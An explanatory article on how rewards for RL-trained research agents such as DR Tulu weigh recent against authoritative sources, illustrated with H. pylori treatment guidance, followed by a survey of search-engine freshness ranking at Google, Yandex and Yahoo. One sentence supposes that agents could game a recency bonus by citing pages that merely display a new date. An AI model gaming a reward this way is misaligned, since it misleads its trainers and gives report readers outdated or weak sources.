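# Recency versus authority in rewards for source choice on time-sensitive research questions

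## What a reward for source choice measures, and why age and authority conflict

A research agent is a language model that searches the web over several steps and writes a report with citations. OpenAI, Google and Perplexity sell such agents, and several academic groups have released open ones. Many developers train them by reinforcement learning, in which a scoring procedure gives each report a number called the reward, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. On a time-sensitive question, one whose correct answer depends on when it is asked, the agent must often choose between a recent page with modest authority and an older page with more. A source has authority if its publisher has expertise, a checking process and some accountability for mistakes. Whether training improves the agent's choice depends on what the reward measures.

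### How a report becomes a number

DR Tulu is an open agent with eight billion parameters, and its developers published their reward formulas. In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026) describe a loop in which the model thinks, calls a tool, cites or answers at each step. A tool call queries a search engine or opens a page, and the returned text is added to the model's context before its next step. The loop ends with the final answer, in which the model wraps each sourced claim in a tag with the identifier of a retrieved snippet.

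During training, the agent writes eight reports on the same question, and Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) compares their rewards. Each report's "advantage" is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes text from reports with a positive advantage more probable and text from reports with a negative advantage less probable. Only differences in reward within the group matter, so if two reports differ solely in the age of a cited page and both score 0.9, they get the same advantage and the model learns nothing about age. The model can then learn to favor newer or better sources only if they correlate with something the reward does measure.

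A program can easily score a short factual answer by comparing it with a known one. A long report has no answer key, and two good reports on the same topic may have almost no sentences in common. Developers therefore use a rubric, which is a written list of criteria, and an LLM judge, a second language model that checks the report against each criterion. Wolfe explains in *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL* that splitting quality into separate criteria gives a more reliable signal and extends reinforcement learning to subjective tasks. DR Tulu's judge scores each criterion 0, 0.5 or 1. The rubric score is the weighted sum of these scores divided by the sum of the positive weights, so a report that fully meets two of three equally weighted criteria and half meets the third scores 2.5/3, or about 0.83.

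### One question, two kinds of claim

The question "What is the recommended first treatment for *Helicobacter pylori*, and does the bacterium cause ulcers?" has two parts, and the answer to the first goes out of date much faster than the answer to the second.

In September 2024 the American College of Gastroenterology (ACG), the professional body of American digestive-disease specialists, replaced its 2017 guideline on treating *H. pylori* infection. The ACG now prefers 14 days of bismuth quadruple therapy for patients who have not been treated before and whose strain's antibiotic susceptibility is unknown, according to *ACG updates guideline on H. pylori treatment* (2024), a notice from the American College of Physicians. The regimen combines bismuth, two antibiotics and an acid-suppressing proton pump inhibitor (PPI). *ACG Guideline for Treatment of Helicobacter pylori Infection in Adults*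 (2025), a summary in *American Family Physician*, notes that this is the guideline's only strong recommendation. Guideline Central's *Treatment of Helicobacter pylori Infection* (2024) lists the guideline's weaker, conditional suggestions for first-line use, including a triple therapy built on the antibiotic rifabutin.

The 2024 guideline partly continued the advice from 2017. Chey, a co-author of the guideline, told Medical Xpress (2024) that the College was already steering doctors away from PPI triple therapy, the older standard regimen, in 2017. In 2024 it advised against that regimen in essentially all circumstances. The 2017 edition also allowed first-line courses of several lengths, from five to fourteen days. A report that relied on the 2017 edition could get the direction of the advice right but its firmness and the length of treatment wrong.

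The causal half has hardly changed in forty years. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren argued in the 1980s that *H. pylori* causes ulcers, and the abstract of the *ACG Clinical Guideline* (2024) still lists peptic ulcer disease among the conditions it causes. This finding is settled, since newer sources repeat it without revising it. The 2017 treatment advice, by contrast, is superseded, because the same body has replaced it with a later statement. A source's date alone therefore does not show whether it has been superseded.

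Age and authority conflict because authoritative documents take time to produce. The College's panel worked through 11 structured clinical questions with GRADE, a formal method for rating evidence, and seven years passed between editions. ACP attributes the substantial changes between them to growing antibiotic resistance, including resistance to clarithromycin. Resistance can keep growing between editions, so towards the end of such an interval a single new study, or a news item about one, may be more accurate than the official document.

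Relying on the newer, less authoritative page also has drawbacks. Medical Xpress gives the new regimen correctly but reports Chey's reason for abandoning the old one as "chloromycetin resistance". Chloromycetin is a trade name for chloramphenicol, a different antibiotic, and the word is almost certainly a slip for clarithromycin. An agent that relied on this page would have reported the right treatment with the wrong explanation. If the search also returns the 2024 guideline, the choice is easy because that document is both the newer and the more authoritative. The choice is hard when the agent has found only the 2017 guideline and the news page.

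### What DR Tulu's citation reward counts

Shao and colleagues add a citation reward to the rubric score. They first extract the report's claims, along with any snippet identifiers attached to each. Every claim then receives two scores.

- **Recall** measures support. For a claim with citations, the judge reads the cited snippets together and rates their support as full (1), partial (0.5) or none (0). For a claim without citations, the judge decides whether it needs one; the score is 0 if it does and 1 if it does not.
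- **Precision** measures relevance. The cited text scores 1 if it is relevant to the claim and 0 if it is not. A claim without citations scores 1 automatically.

The claim's overall score is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × recall × precision / (recall + precision), or 0 when both are 0. Full support from relevant text gives 1, partial support gives 0.67, and no support gives 0. A separate check looks at the identifiers: of all those the report cites, what fraction resolves to a snippet that the agent really retrieved? An invented identifier lowers this fraction, and a report with no citations scores 0 on it. The parts combine with fixed weights:

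citation reward = 0.6 × average claim score + 0.4 × fraction of valid identifiers

Suppose a report has four claims, three fully supported and one partially supported, and contains no invented identifiers. Its average claim score is 0.92 and its citation reward is 0.95.

Suppose one report recommends PPI triple therapy and cites an old page that recommends it, while another recommends bismuth quadruple therapy and cites the 2024 guideline. Both reports earn the full 1.0 because their claims match their sources and their identifiers resolve. The formula has no variable for a source's date or publisher. A date can matter only if the claim includes one. If the report states that triple therapy is the recommended treatment "as of 2026", a judge could reasonably find that an undated snippet does not fully support it, but an agent can avoid this by leaving out the date.

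This reward is reasonable for its purpose, which is to stop the agent from inventing citations or attaching them to claims they do not support. In the final run, Shao and colleagues switched it off after step 650 of 4,000, because it had converged and its many judge calls slowed training, and restored it at step 3,350 after citation performance had dropped. In a separate comparison, they found that runs with and without it performed about equally well, and they credit the rubric reward with the gains. If DR Tulu's reward favours current or authoritative sources, the preference has to come from the rubrics.

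### Whether the rubrics add what the formula lacks

DR Tulu uses two kinds of rubric. Before training, a language model reads search results for each question and writes criteria for a good answer, tying them to particular snippets. During training, another model compares the eight reports and proposes further criteria that separate the good from the bad. The system keeps at most five of these per question, choosing those on which the reports' scores vary most. The prompts printed in the paper for both steps call for specific and testable criteria, but neither mentions the date or standing of a source. A model could still write a criterion such as "relies on the current guideline", but the judge that applies it receives only the question, the report and the criterion. Without the cited pages, the judge would have to rely on the report's own description of them.

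The reward can still favor current information if the criteria themselves contain it. Shao and colleagues found that 56% of the criteria written from search results asserted a specific fact, against 22% of those a model wrote without searching. For the *Helicobacter* question, a search that finds the 2024 guideline could produce the criterion "names bismuth quadruple therapy as the first choice", and an agent relying on the older advice would then lose points. But if the search returns mainly older pages, the criterion may favor the older advice, and the initial criteria stay in force throughout training. Comparing reports partly remedies this, because a new criterion might be added if even one of the eight reports finds the new guideline. If none does, the comparison can't show that it is missing.

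The preference for good and recent sources enters DR Tulu's training before reinforcement learning, when the model learns to imitate thousands of example searches, many written by GPT-5. GPT-5's prompt for these examples included instructions to prefer authoritative sources and to "prioritize recent work for fast-moving areas". That is close to the right rule because it ties the value of recency to how fast the subject moves. DR Tulu's own system prompt has no such instruction, although one of its search tools can filter papers by year. The model therefore starts reinforcement learning with whatever preference it learned from the examples, and the reward does not directly reinforce it.

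### The same pattern in later systems

*DEEPRUBRIC* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) is one of two other 2026 projects that built on this design. Its total reward gives a weight of 0.5 to the rubric, 0.2 each to citations and format, and 0.1 to searching enough. The citation reward keeps DR Tulu's claim scores and extends the identifier check to favour citations that mark a meaningful stretch of text, are spread across the report, and draw on up to six distinct snippets. Six snippets from obscure pages satisfy this check as well as six from clinical guidelines. The agent also trains on fixed collections drawn from Wikipedia and scholarly papers, so in training it never sees a page newer than the collection. Zhu, Wei and colleagues list rapidly changing information among the areas their data may cover poorly.

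Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DR.CREDIT*, put more weight on the rubric:

| Component of the final-report reward | Weight |
|---|---|
| Rubric | 0.70 |
| Citation | 0.15 |
| Format | 0.05 |
| Search | 0.05 |
| Length | 0.05 |

The citation component again splits into 0.4 for valid identifiers and 0.6 for support, which leaves support with at most 0.09 of the total. The judge is explicitly instructed to assess factual entailment, "not writing quality or source authority". This is a sensible rule for checking support, because a judge that gives weight to a famous publisher may overlook that the cited passage does not contain the claim. But no other component of the final-report reward measures source authority.

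Dr.Credit also has a second signal, in which authority plays a small part. Besides scoring the final report, the system credits each page visit according to how much new support the page adds for each rubric criterion. A page that repeats a known fact normally earns nothing, but the judge may give credit for "a materially stronger source". The instructions do not define "stronger", and the judge receives each page's address and extracted text but no separate publication date. A related prompt for crediting search snippets rules out facts that concern the wrong time, which guards against a mismatch with the criterion but does not favor the newer of two pages. Zhu, Wang and colleagues report that removing both visit and snippet credit lowered scores by 3.5 points on average across three benchmarks, but they did not test the clause about stronger sources separately, so its effect is unknown.

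### Two ways to get the repair wrong

The obvious fix is to add the missing terms to the reward. A recency bonus grows as the cited source gets newer, and an authority bonus grows with the source's standing. Each bonus corrects the answer to one half of the *Helicobacter* question but can make the answer to the other half worse.

A recency bonus can reward newness that adds nothing. Suppose some reports support the causal claim with a paper from 1984 and others with last month's post on a health website. Both earn the same citation reward, so the bonus gives the reports citing the post a higher total. Keeping the bonus small helps less than one might expect, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If four of eight otherwise equal reports earn a bonus of 0.01, their advantage is about 0.94, the same as with a bonus of 0.1. In practice, other differences between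 reports dilute this effect, but a tiny bonus can still steer the choice when rewards are nearly tied. The bonus can also fail on the treatment claim. Chey told Medical Xpress that PPI triple therapy still dominated American first-line prescriptions in 2024, so a new page describing common practice could easily present the superseded regimen.

An authority bonus leads to the opposite error of rewarding outdated sources because their publisher is respected. The College published both the 2017 and the 2024 guideline, so both get the same score if the score is based on the publisher, and the 2017 edition ranks above a news item that reports the current advice correctly.

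Adding both bonuses and tuning the balance does not solve the problem either. Suppose that in late 2024 the agent must choose between the 2017 guideline and a new news item for the treatment claim, and between the 1984 paper and a new blog post for the causal claim. The age gaps are seven and forty years. Suppose also that the older source leads by the same amount, *g*, on authority in both cases, and that the recency bonus is worth *b* points per year. To favour the news item on treatment, 7*b* has to exceed *g*. To favour the 1984 paper on causation, 40*b* has to stay below *g*. No positive *g* and *b* satisfy both conditions, and the bonus penalises the 1984 paper most, although it least needs replacing. A different curve does not help as long as the bonus never rises with a source's age, because the forty-year-old paper still loses at least as much as the seven-year-old guideline. Agents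 could also learn to game the bonus by choosing pages that merely display a new date. The balance has to depend on the claim, which is why some rewards set it claim by claim.

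## Detecting whether a question needs recent sources

To balance recency against authority for each claim, a reward needs an estimate of how much the claim depends on recent sources. Search engines faced a version of this problem long before research agents did. Google's *Giving you fresher, more recent search results* (2011) notes that someone who types "olympics" probably wants the coming Games, while a tomato sauce recipe can be several years old and still useful. Neither query mentions a date, so the engine has to infer whether the user needs recent results.

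Google promotes new pages only for queries that seem to call for them, an approach it calls "query deserves freshness". The Next Web (2011) traces public discussion of it to a 2007 New York Times article. By 2011 Google was describing three kinds of query that qualify: those about recent events or hot topics, those about recurring events such as elections and company earnings, and those about subjects such as camera reviews, where information changes often without any event behind it. A 2011 update changed at least one result for roughly 35% of searches, although Google estimated that an average user would notice the change in only 6–10%. Google still lists "query deserves freshness" systems in its guide to Search ranking.

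### Bursts of interest

In 2012 Google filed for a patent on one way to measure the need, and Google Patents' *Freshness-based ranking* gives the text of the version granted in 2014. Most of its signals are counts over a recent period, such as the past day or month:

- how often people submit the query, and how often they submit it as a news search;
- how often its words appear on new blog, social-network and news pages;
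- how often people click on news results for it.

The system can put the counts on one scale by turning each into a percentile, and then take the highest. One strong signal is therefore enough to mark a query as "fresh seeking".

Another signal compares recent clicks with clicks over a longer period. The system counts a result as seen if the user clicked on it or on something below it. Suppose users clicked on 20 of every 100 results they saw for a query over a year, and on 30 of every 100 in the past month. The ratio is 1.5. In the patent, a high ratio is a sign that users prefer newer pages, and a low ratio is a sign that they prefer older ones. The signal can therefore favor older pages, unlike a plain recency bonus. However, the ratio doesn't reliably measure a preference for newer pages, because it would also rise if the engine got better at putting the right page on top. The patent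 also doesn't show whether Google used the method in this form or how well it worked.

### Yandex's graded estimate

For many queries, some searchers want fresh results and others don't. When Michael Jackson died in June 2009, many people who searched for his name wanted the news, but others wanted his biography or discography. This is the leading example in *Recency Ranking by Diversification of Result Set* (2011), by Styskin, Romanenko and colleagues at the Russian search engine Yandex. Their system estimates the probability that a searcher wants recent content, then mixes recent pages into the results accordingly.

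The estimate starts from human labels. Each day for three weeks, judges gave every query from that day one of four probabilities. A query strictly about a current event, such as "flood in thailand" on the day of the flood, got 0.95. "Oscar" on the day of the ceremony got 0.75, because many users would also want ordinary results. "Britney spears" got 0.25, because a fan might always want something new. All other queries got 0. Three judges labelled each of the 4,000 queries. Their average Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, was 0.76, which is usually considered substantial.

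A regression model then learned to predict the probability from about 30 features. The most useful features measured how closely the query matched the language of recent searches, social posts and news, and how likely users were to click on a news item. Before labelling began, the team had dropped every query that fell below a small threshold on every feature. This excluded queries that showed no burst of activity, even if their answers had changed the day before.

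The system builds the results page from two lists, the ordinary results and the same results limited to pages no more than three days old. It fills one position at a time with the page that most improves the average user's chance of finding something useful. In a simplified case, suppose 70% of searchers want news and 30% want background, and each page satisfies 60% of the people it suits and nobody else. A fresh page goes first because more searchers want news. That leaves 28% of all searchers still wanting news and 30% still wanting background, so an ordinary page goes second. Only 12% then still want background, so another fresh page goes third.

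Styskin and colleagues chose the three-day window because interest in a new event lasted about three days on average in their analysis of 100,000 queries. They acknowledged that the window should depend on the query. Three days would be far too short for medical advice. The 2024 *Helicobacter* guideline would have stopped counting as fresh three days after publication, when it was still the College's newest advice.

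In offline tests, the team trained the model on half of the labelled queries and measured the quality of the mixed results on the other half. Most of the gain came from queries with a probability between 0.3 and 0.8. Queries with the highest probabilities gained little because they already returned fresh pages, as "europe alert icelandic ash cloud" did on the day of the eruption. Small errors in the probability did little harm, but quality fell quickly as the errors grew.

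The online test ran for 13 days in March 2011, with about 10 million queries in each group.

| Measure | Ordinary results | Mixed results |
|---|---|---|
| Queries with no click | 33.65% | 32.77% |
| Time to first click | 10.95 s | 10.76 s |
| Queries with a click on the first result | 44.22% | 45.31% |
| Queries with a click on the second result | 14.88% | 14.92% |
| Average position of first click | 1.91 | 1.87 |

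Every difference was statistically significant at the 1% level and in the direction the team wanted. The effects are small, as expected if most queries have little need of fresh pages. The drop in queries without a click, for example, amounts to about one query in 114. Clicks also show only that users found something they wanted to open, not that the page was right, which matters most in a research report.

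### Shifts in vocabulary

Methods that look for bursts of searching or publishing miss queries whose answers change while interest stays level. *How Fresh Do You Want Your Search Results?* (Cheng, Arvanitis and Hristidis, 2013) gives the example "credit card overdraft fees". People search for it and publishers write about it at fairly constant rates, but banks change their policies and older pages go out of date.

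Cheng and colleagues looked instead at whether the wording of the results changes over time. For each of 119 queries they collected the top 400 results from every year between 2007 and 2011 and from the first half of 2012. They then worked out how often each word appeared in the titles and snippets from each period, and compared neighbouring periods by their Kullback-Leibler divergence:

divergence = Σ P(t) × log(P(t) / R(t))

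Here P(t) is the share of word *t* in one period, R(t) is its share in the next, and the sum runs over all words. If no word's share changes, the divergence is zero. If "clarithromycin" makes up 4% of the words in one year's results and 1% in the next year's, it contributes 0.04 × log 4, or about 0.055 with natural logarithms. The query's timeliness score is the average divergence over all pairs of neighbouring periods.

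The team compared the scores with a survey of students and online workers, who chose how old a result could be for each query. Respondents had no time preference for "public speaking tips", which scored 0.163. The average acceptable age was 3.5 months for "smartphone reviews", which scored 0.298, and about nine days for "California lottery results", which scored 0.382. Across all the queries, the correlation between score and acceptable age was −0.427, meaning that faster change went with a lower acceptable age. Changes in the number of published pages had correlations with acceptable age of about −0.28 to −0.30, and changes in the number of searches only −0.13.

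The correlation that Cheng and colleagues call strong accounts for only about 18% of the variation in people's answers. The answers are also an imperfect target, since someone who hasn't heard that a bank changed its fees may see no need for a recent page. The method still has a practical advantage for training research agents, because an academic group has no log of millions of searches but can retrieve pages from different years and compare them.

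The method's weakness is that it detects changes late. Yearly periods gave the best results, and weekly ones reduced the correlation to −0.298. A guideline published last month would hardly affect a comparison of whole years, and a fee could change while nearly all the surrounding words stayed the same.

### Classifying the question itself

Research on question answering classifies questions more directly, by how often their answers change. *FreshLLMs* (Vu, Iyyer and colleagues, 2023) introduced FreshQA, a test of 600 questions in four equal groups. Answers to never-changing questions almost never change (the breed of dog Queen Elizabeth II was famous for keeping), answers to slow-changing questions typically change over several years (the number of models Tesla offers), and answers to fast-changing questions typically change within a year (Brad Pitt's latest film). The fourth group contains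 questions with a false premise, which the model has to correct.

A question can move between these classes. One about how long Elon Musk has been married to his current spouse had a false premise when the team wrote it, but would become fast-changing if he remarried. The team therefore gave each question a next review date.

The class alone can't settle which source to use. One never-changing example asks whether Virginia Woolf's *To the Lighthouse* has entered the public domain in the United States. It did in 2023, and the answer will presumably stay "yes", but a reliable page from 2022 would give the wrong answer. The class describes how often the answer is likely to change from now on, whereas a reward for source choice must also account for whether the answer has changed since the source appeared. Vu and colleagues asked the question writers to record the year of the last change, which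 is much closer to what such a reward requires.

Later work includes both simpler and finer classifications. *Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?* (Pletenev, Marina and colleagues) uses only two classes, evergreen and mutable, but covers several languages. *How often do Answers Change?* (Piryani, Mert and Jatowt, 2026) uses twelve, based on the expected time until the answer first changes, from "within an hour" to "not expected to change". It also labels each question by whether that expected time is itself stable. The question of when an annual conference takes place is "stationary" because it always belongs to the same class. The question of who leads the Olympic medal table is "non-stationary" because the answer changes by the hour during the Games and not at all between them.

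Piryani and colleagues' dataset, RecencyQA, has 4,031 questions, of which 2,910 are labelled stationary. Some of the questions come from earlier datasets, including FreshQA, and a language model wrote the rest. To label each question, the researchers asked Llama 3.3 to classify it 13 times and took the most common answer. Three other models then voted on whether the question was stationary, but if Llama's 13 answers varied, it was labelled non-stationary whatever the vote. This rule doesn't separate non-stationary questions from those the model is unsure about, since its answers may vary between "a few years" and "many years" in either case.

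Six graduate students then checked a sample of 240 questions. A majority agreed with the dataset's recency class on 76% of the questions, or 81% if a neighbouring class also counted, and with its stationarity label on 78%. A model that disagrees with the dataset may therefore sometimes be right.

The team tested how well six open models could sort questions into twelve classes from the question text alone. Google's Gemma 3, with a few examples in its prompt, had the best exact accuracy at 52%, or 79% when neighbouring classes also counted as correct. Without examples, the six models scored between 29% and 40%. The eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 fell below 3% with examples, well under the 8% expected from random guessing, so the prompt probably confused it in some way unrelated to time. None of the six is a current frontier model, and a stronger model might do much better.

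Even the tolerant score should be read with care. Seven of the twelve classes cover a month or less, while most claims in a research report belong near the slow end of the scale, where "many years" and "never" are neighbours. The score therefore counts a confusion between those two as nearly right. That confusion can matter a great deal for source choice, because a clinical guideline that lasts seven years could be mistaken for a finding that lasts indefinitely.

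Piryani and colleagues also added a short description of the circumstances to each question. They conclude that this often hurts performance on stationary questions, apparently because models give too much weight to any temporal cue. Their results only partly support this conclusion. Accuracy on stationary questions fell in 5 of the 18 combinations of model and prompt and rose in the other 13, though gains were generally larger on non-stationary questions.

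In a stricter test, Gemma classified the same question in two situations that called for different classes. With examples in the prompt, it was right 47% of the time in one situation and 45% in the other, but right in both only 15% of the time. If its successes had been independent, it would have been right in both about 21% of the time. Gemma often seems to have kept the same estimate when the situation changed.

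### Where detection breaks

Most of these methods fail on low-traffic topics that have just changed. A new guideline for gastroenterologists is unlikely to cause much of a burst in general search traffic, and the wording of search results will shift only after enough publishers have rewritten their pages. A classifier that reads the question might correctly estimate that treatment advice changes every few years, and a system might then accept a source from last year as recent enough. That would have been a mistake for *H. pylori* in October 2024, because the College had replaced its advice the month before. Decay rates in general have this limit, because an average rate of change cannot show whether a change has just happened.

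The opposite failure occurs when a topic is in the news but the relevant facts are settled. Michael Jackson's death caused a burst of searches, but the date of his first album stayed the same. Similarly, a widely reported trial of a new antibiotic could raise every burst signal for "Helicobacter pylori". A system that relied on those signals would then require recent sources for the claim that the bacterium causes ulcers, even though the trial would have no bearing on that claim.

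Research questions often combine a part that needs recent sources with a part that doesn't, so a single label for the whole question is wrong about one of them. In the two-part *Helicobacter* question, for example, the treatment half determines the label, because under the definition Piryani and colleagues use, the class depends on when the answer *first* changes. The causal half is then wrongly labeled as needing recent sources. Averaging the two halves would make the preference for new sources too weak for treatment and too strong for causation.

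Yandex's approach of mixing old and new pages doesn't work here either. It works for a results page because each searcher can pick out what they need, but in a report the agent has already attached each source to a claim. A report that cites the 2017 guideline for the treatment of ulcers and last month's blog post for their cause balances old and new sources, but the treatment is the claim that needs the recent source.

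### Estimating the need claim by claim

A detector should therefore assess each claim separately. For the treatment claim, it should find that the answer changes every few years and last changed in September 2024, so a source from before that date needs checking against the newer guideline. For the causal claim, it should find that the answer has been stable for decades, so a source's age is no reason to replace it. These two estimates would let a reward favour the news item over the 2017 guideline on treatment without penalising the 1984 paper for its age.

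DR Tulu's citation reward already splits a report into claims before checking their support, and the same judge could estimate how quickly each claim changes. That would add to the judge calls, which already slowed training. It would also depend on careful extraction. "The College advises against PPI triple therapy" and "In 2017 the College was steering doctors away from PPI triple therapy" look alike, but only the first needs the newest guideline. If the extraction step drops "In 2017", the detector will wrongly require a recent source instead of the older, correct one.

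The system also can't tell from the text of a claim that a usually stable topic changed last month. A judge trained on the older advice may accept it as correct. To catch such a change, the system has to search for a later edition, a correction or a withdrawal, even when the estimated rate of change is low. This can be fairly easy when the claim rests on an official document, since the same publisher usually issues the replacement. It is harder when the claim rests on a scattered literature, because no single page records the change.

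## How search ranking combines freshness with relevance and authority

After a search engine identifies a query as needing recent results, it still has to rank new pages against older ones that cover the topic better or come from more authoritative publishers. Researchers at Yahoo described this problem in detail between 2009 and 2016. Their solutions range from a fixed table of grades to a model that learns a different balance for each query. Most of them treat authority as part of relevance, so we can learn more from them about how to weigh freshness against overall quality, and less about how to weigh it against authority alone.

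### Yahoo's table of grades

Search engines learn to rank partly from results that human editors have graded. In *Incorporating recency in network search using machine learning*, a Yahoo patent filed in 2009, Dong, Chang and colleagues (2014) describe how to build freshness into those grades. The group presented the same approach in a 2010 research paper. An editor first grades a page as perfect, excellent, good, fair or bad for the query, ignoring time. This grade covers the page's usefulness, its content and the authority of its site. The editor then adjusts the grade for recency alone. A somewhat outdated page loses one grade, and a very outdated one loses two.

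The patent's example is an ongoing airplane hijacking. A week-old report of the initial hijacking may match the query closely, but it loses grades because it no longer gives the latest news. A few-hours-old report on the negotiations can gain one or two grades, even if it also contains unrelated stories.

Yahoo's later scheme was less generous to new pages. *Ranking Relevance in Yahoo Search* (Yin and colleagues, 2016) sorts pages into five freshness classes and gives the adjusted grade for each combination:

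| Freshness class | Originally perfect | Originally excellent | Originally good | Originally fair | Originally bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very fresh | Perfect | Perfect | Good | Fair | Bad |
| Fresh | Perfect | Excellent | Good | Fair | Bad |
| Slightly outdated | Excellent | Good | Fair | Bad | Bad |
| Stale | Good | Fair | Bad | Bad | Bad |
| Not time-sensitive | Perfect | Excellent | Good | Fair | Bad |

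Staleness can lower a page's grade more than freshness can raise it. A slightly outdated page drops one grade and a stale page drops two, unless it reaches the bottom of the scale first. Freshness raises the grade in only one cell of the table, where a very fresh page goes from excellent to perfect. A very fresh page rated good stays good, and a bad page stays bad however new it is. Pages for which time does not matter keep their original grade.

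The table can rank the sources correctly for both halves of the *Helicobacter* question. Suppose that in late 2024 an editor, ignoring age, grades the 2017 guideline perfect for the treatment question and an accurate news item excellent. The guideline is stale, so it drops to good, and the news item ranks higher. For the causal question, suppose the 1984 paper is perfect and a new blog post is good. Neither is time-sensitive, so both keep their grades and the paper ranks higher. No bonus based on age alone could get both choices right in the earlier example, but the table can because its rows record whether a page is out of date for the query.

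The two-grade limit is less suitable for advice that a publisher has replaced. If the news item had been good instead of excellent, it would have tied with the 2017 guideline. If it had been only fair, it would have ranked below the guideline, even though its advice was current and the guideline's was not. A limited penalty makes sense for a week-old news story, which is usually still partly useful, but a superseded treatment recommendation may be wrong for today's patients, however good the document is.

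Dong and colleagues report that, among 1,888 time-sensitive pages with known dates, editors left 1,259 unchanged, demoted 534 by one grade and demoted 95 by two. Most of the unchanged pages were no more than 10 days old, and most of those demoted by one grade were no more than 60 days old. These ages reflect the sample, which came from queries about breaking news and other current topics. A reward that used the same cut-offs would treat a three-month-old clinical guideline as thoroughly outdated.

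According to the patent, fixed steps may be too harsh for some results and too mild for others, although the group's experiments suggested that they suited most. The patent also calls for editors to judge results soon after collecting them, because the right grade can change. During the swine flu outbreak of April 2009, for example, an article reporting the virus's discovery could deserve a high grade one week and a lower one the next.

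### Training a ranker on the adjusted grades

Editors can grade only a tiny fraction of the results that a search engine has to rank, so a model learns from their grades to rank the rest. Dong and colleagues use GBRank, an algorithm that learns from pairs of pages. If page *x* has a higher adjusted grade than page *y* for the same query, training penalises the model unless it scores *x* above *y* by a set margin. The margin can grow with the difference in grades, so that the required gap in scores is larger between a perfect page and a fair one than between a perfect page and an excellent one.

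Grades that include freshness go out of date, so Yahoo had far fewer of them than ordinary relevance grades. The patent therefore proposes several ways to use both. One is to train on the combined data but give the freshness-adjusted grades extra weight. The designers' choice of weight largely determined how much a page's age affected the model's rankings. With a weight of 0, the five strongest recency features ranked 63rd in importance on average among all the features, compared with about 20th with a weight of 4.

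The patent suggests giving an undated page a very large default age, such as 10 million days, because a default of zero would make it look brand new.

Yin and colleagues kept the existing relevance ranker and added a freshness component to it:

score(*x*) = relevance(*x*) + freshness(*x*) if *x* is time-sensitive

score(*x*) = relevance(*x*) otherwise

Here *x* is a combination of query and page. A classifier trained on the editors' labels predicts whether the combination is time-sensitive. Its negative examples come from the "not time-sensitive" row of the table, and its positive examples from the other four rows. The freshness component then learns the adjustment that brings the ranking closest to the adjusted grades. Like a recency bonus, this adjustment is added to the score, but its size is learned from examples and it applies only to combinations classified as time-sensitive.

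The team tested the new ranker on 500 recency-sensitive queries from a full year of searches. They scored its results with three versions of discounted cumulative gain (DCG), a measure that adds up the grades of the top results and gives more weight to higher positions. One version used the original relevance grades, one the freshness labels, and one the adjusted grades.

| Measure over the first five results | Relevance ranker | With freshness added | Change |
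|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 9.175 | 9.334 | +1.7% |
| Freshness | 11.549 | 12.355 | +7.0% |
| Adjusted grade | 7.875 | 8.264 | +4.9% |

Freshness improved the most, and relevance rose slightly, so the ranker could find fresher pages for these queries without giving up quality. The test provides little evidence about mistakes by the classifier, since all 500 queries really were recency-sensitive. Dong and colleagues warn that a recency ranker can make results worse when time does not matter, so they also apply theirs only to queries that a classifier has selected.

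One of Yin and colleagues' examples is a search for "holly bobo", the victim in a Tennessee murder case. Both rankers put Wikipedia's article first. Below it, the older ranker placed an ABC News topic page and a CNN report from February 2015, while the new one placed two local news reports from November 2015 and February 2016. The new ranking is good for someone following the case, but anyone using the local stories in a report would need to check whether they supported its particular claims.

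### Letting the balance depend on the query

In Yahoo's table, one grade of quality offsets the same amount of staleness for every time-sensitive query, whether it concerns a plane crash or a tax rule. Dai, Shokouhi and Davison (2011), in *Learning to Rank for Freshness and Relevance*, wanted this trade-off to vary between queries. They point out that freshness and relevance often go together for news queries but are more independent for queries where time matters little, so improving one may not help the other and may even harm it.

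Their system optimises both at once and adjusts the trade-off to how the query relates to time. It infers that relationship from the documents an initial search returns. A query whose results cluster around last week, for example, looks different from one whose results are spread over ten years. Dai and colleagues tested the method on a large archive of web pages and report that the experiments support it.

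The way they combined the two grades also matters. According to Wang, Dong and colleagues (2012), in *Joint Relevance and Freshness Learning From Clickthroughs for News Search*, Dai's team used a weighted harmonic mean and set the weights by hand. In general, the weighted harmonic mean of a relevance score *R* and a freshness score *F*, with weight *w* on freshness, is

1 / (*w*/*F* + (1 − *w*)/*R*)

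The weighted harmonic mean of freshness and relevance is low if either score is low, unless that score has very little weight. With equal weights, a page with a freshness of 0.9 and a relevance of 0.1 gets 0.18, whereas an ordinary average would give it 0.5. A new page therefore can't rank highly on freshness alone. DR Tulu's citation reward combines support and relevance in the same way, with equal weights.

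For settled findings, however, a small error in the freshness weight can greatly lower a score based on the harmonic mean. Suppose the 1984 *Helicobacter* paper has a relevance of 0.9 and a freshness of 0.1. Freshness should have no weight for the causal claim, which would leave the paper's score at 0.9. If the system wrongly sets the weight to 0.1, the score falls to 0.5, whereas an ordinary weighted average would fall only to 0.82. The harmonic mean works well when a source must be both relevant and recent, but many claims do not need a recent source.

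In *Multi-Objective Optimization in Learning to Rank*, Dai, Shokouhi and Davison also raise the more general objection that combined grades usually come from heuristics that ignore how the separate qualities correlate. Freshness and authority are probably correlated. If newer pages tend to have less authority, raising the weight on freshness will also lower the average authority of the top results, even if the weight on authority stays the same.

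### Learning the balance from clicks

Wang and colleagues at the University of Illinois and Yahoo tried to learn the balance between freshness and relevance from users instead of setting it in advance. They studied news search, where a story can become outdated within a day. Articles on the launch of the iPhone 4S were highly relevant to a search for Apple on October 4, 2011, but less so a day later, when Steve Jobs died. But for "bin laden death", they argue that an older report with better coverage and more authority may be the better result.

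They first checked how well the fixed demotion rule from Dong's 2010 paper predicted clicks. On August 10, 2011, editors graded results from the previous day, and the team adjusted those grades using the rule. The correlation between the adjusted grade and the click rate averaged 0.58, with a standard deviation of 0.64 across queries, so the rule fitted some queries well and others hardly at all.

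In the model that Wang and colleagues proposed, a user's overall impression of a page is

impression = α × freshness + (1 − α) × relevance

The freshness weight α lies between 0 and 1 and depends on the query. With an α of 0.8, a page that scores 0.9 on freshness and 0.5 on relevance gets 0.82, while a page with those scores reversed gets 0.58. With an α of 0.2, the second page scores higher by the same margin.

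The system infers freshness, relevance and α without labels, using pairs of results in which the user clicked on one and skipped the other. It assumes that the clicked page made the better impression. Training alternates between two steps. The first holds α fixed for each query and fits the freshness and relevance models to the clicks. The second holds those models fixed and adjusts how α depends on the query. The steps repeat until the estimates settle.

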